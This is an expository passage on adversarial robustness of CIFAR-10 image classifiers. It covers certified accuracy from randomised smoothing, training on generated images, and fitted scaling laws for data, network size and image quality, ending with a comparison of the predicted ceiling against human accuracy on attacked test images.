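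Carmon and colleagues also used attacks to measure their 62.5%, so stronger attacks might lower it. They therefore repeated the comparison with randomised smoothing, which classifies many copies of an input with random noise added and returns the most common label. One can then calculate a radius within which, with high confidence, no attack changes that label. At an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, adding the 500,000 pictures raised this certified accuracy from 58.6% to 63.8%, a gain that can't be due to a weak attack.

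### Images from generative models

The owners of 80 Million Tiny Images later withdrew it because it contained offensive pictures. Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, showed that CIFAR-10 training did not require it. They trained a generative model, which produces new pictures resembling its training data, on only the 50,000 training images. An ordinary classifier trained on the same images assigned pseudo-labels to the generated images. They then trained a robust network on a mixture of real and generated images.

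At radius 8/255 their best network reached a robust accuracy of 66.1%. The best earlier result was 57.1% without outside images and 65.9% with them. On CIFAR-100 they reached 33.5%, which is 3.3 points above the best earlier network trained without outside images.

Even very poor generated images helped a little. Gowal and colleagues fitted a Gaussian distribution to the pixels of each class and drew 100,000 samples per class, which look like coloured blurs. Robust accuracy rose by 0.9 points when these samples made up a fifth of each training batch, but fell when they made up more than half. Their explanation assumes that the ordinary classifier labels realistic images correctly, that the generator almost never produces an image it mislabels, and that every realistic image has some chance of appearing. Under these conditions, a network of unlimited size could learn the correct labels from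 any mixture of real and generated images. A real network has to use part of its capacity to fit the blurs, so too many of them lower its robust accuracy.

Generated images provide different evidence about sample complexity from additional photographs. The generator and the classifier that labels its output have learned only from the 50,000 training images, so the whole procedure is still a learner with n = 50,000, and lower bounds on the number of examples apply to it unchanged. In the Gaussian model, the method would gain nothing over averaging, since samples from a fitted Gaussian only reproduce the average of the training data with fresh noise. A gain of nine points on photographs therefore means that earlier methods left much of the information in the training set unused, which supports the view of Yang and colleagues that the training methods are partly responsible.

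Better generators raised robust accuracy further. Wang, Pang and colleagues reached 70.7% in 2023 with a newer diffusion model, a generator that turns random noise into a picture step by step. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reported 73.7%, with a standard accuracy of 93.7%. Both robust accuracies were measured with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that the public leaderboard RobustBench uses to compare networks. The 2024 network has 366 million parameters and processed 500 million images in training, drawn from 300 million distinct generated images and the original training set.

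### What each further tenfold of data adds

Between 2019 and 2024 the networks, the computation and the quality of the images all changed along with their number. Bartoldson and colleagues separated these influences by training eight sizes of one network design, from 6 to 316 million parameters, on 5 to 100 million generated images of varying quality. They measured quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is zero when these agree. A network almost never saw the same image twice. The loss on attacked test images closely followed the formula

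loss = 6.69/p^0.24 + 9.89·(1 + FID)^(−0.28)/n^0.23 + 0.48·(1 + FID)^0.16

where p is the number of parameters and n the number of generated images. The first term falls as the network grows and the second as the data grow. The third remains however large both become, and only better images lower it. A second fit converts the loss into robust accuracy, which is about 125.8% minus 75 points per unit of loss.

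With 316 million parameters and images from the best generator (FID 1.65), these formulas give:

| Generated images | Predicted robust accuracy | Gain from the last tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 62.9% | |
| 50 million | 69.6% | 6.7 points |
| 500 million | 73.5% | 3.9 points |
| 5 billion | 75.8% | 2.3 points |
| 50 billion | 77.2% | 1.4 points |

The last three rows extrapolate beyond the experiments behind the formula, though the third agrees well with the result of the network that reached 73.7%. The formula is for an attack that gives figures about one point higher than AutoAttack. Each tenfold increase in data brings about 59% of the previous one's gain. The first adds two points per doubling and the second adds 1.2. Prach and Lampert found about five points per doubling on subsets of the real CIFAR-10 images, but they used much smaller data sets and a different measure of robustness.

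A network ten times larger, with 3.2 billion parameters, would add about 1.9 points at any of these data sizes. The quality of the images can matter as much as their number:

| Image quality (FID) | 50 million images, 316 million parameters | Unlimited images and parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 6.79 | 64% | 76% |
| 1.65 | 70% | 84% |
| 0 | 73% | 90% |

At 50 million images, switching from the first generator to the second improves the result by 5.4 points, more than a further tenfold increase in data does. The row for FID 0 is used to represent unlimited real photographs, but treating it this way is risky because a generator that merely copied its training images would also score close to zero, and its images would add no new information for training.

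Computation grows with p·n, so on a fixed budget a larger network can process fewer images. According to the formula, network size and the number of images should grow at about the same rate, and the 2023 network was too large for its data. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this by using the same amount of computation to train a network of 79 million parameters instead of 267 million, which let it process about three times as many images. The smaller network reached 71.6%, compared with 70.7% for the larger one. Neither size nor computation can explain the improvement, because the network was smaller and the budget was the same.

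Computation also limits further gains. Each training step takes about nine times as much computation as in ordinary training, mostly because of the ten attack steps on every image. Training the 2024 network took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching people would take about 10³⁰ operations, even with unlimited perfect images, which would occupy 25,000 of the fastest processors of the time for roughly 3,000 years. These results are for one network design on CIFAR-10, and the researchers say the pattern needs testing on other data, such as ImageNet.

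### The predicted limit and the comparison with people

The 90% in the last table is the predicted ceiling for this way of training, but its exact value is uncertain. A second formula that Bartoldson and colleagues fitted to the experiments gives a ceiling nearer 87% if one converts the loss in the same way.

To find out why there should be a ceiling, three members of the team classified the 2,629 attacked test images that had fooled their best network. They got 64% right on average. Assuming they would also have been right on the 7,371 images that the network got right, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.5%. The team judged that 727 of the images no longer looked like their original class. Some were unrecognisable, and 39% of the 727 looked so much like a different class that most of the three people made the same mistake as the network. Excluding all 727 images raises the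 network's robust accuracy to 79.5% and the estimate for people to 96.5%.

Bartoldson and colleagues think the ceiling comes from invalid images because the two figures agree at about 90%. The agreement may be partly coincidence. The human figure comes from only three colleagues, and the attack targeted the network, so an attack aimed at people might fool them more often. The formula's figure depends on extrapolating to images of higher quality than any generator had produced.

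A limit on human accuracy also does not apply to every classifier. Under the usual definition of robustness, a picture of a horse that an attacker has turned into a convincing dog still counts as a horse. Yang and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 images of different classes lie more than 2r apart, so some function gives the original label to every attacked version of every image in the data set, including the 727. That function would have to label as horses some pictures that people see as dogs, so above a certain point a higher score on this test may mean less agreement with human judgement.
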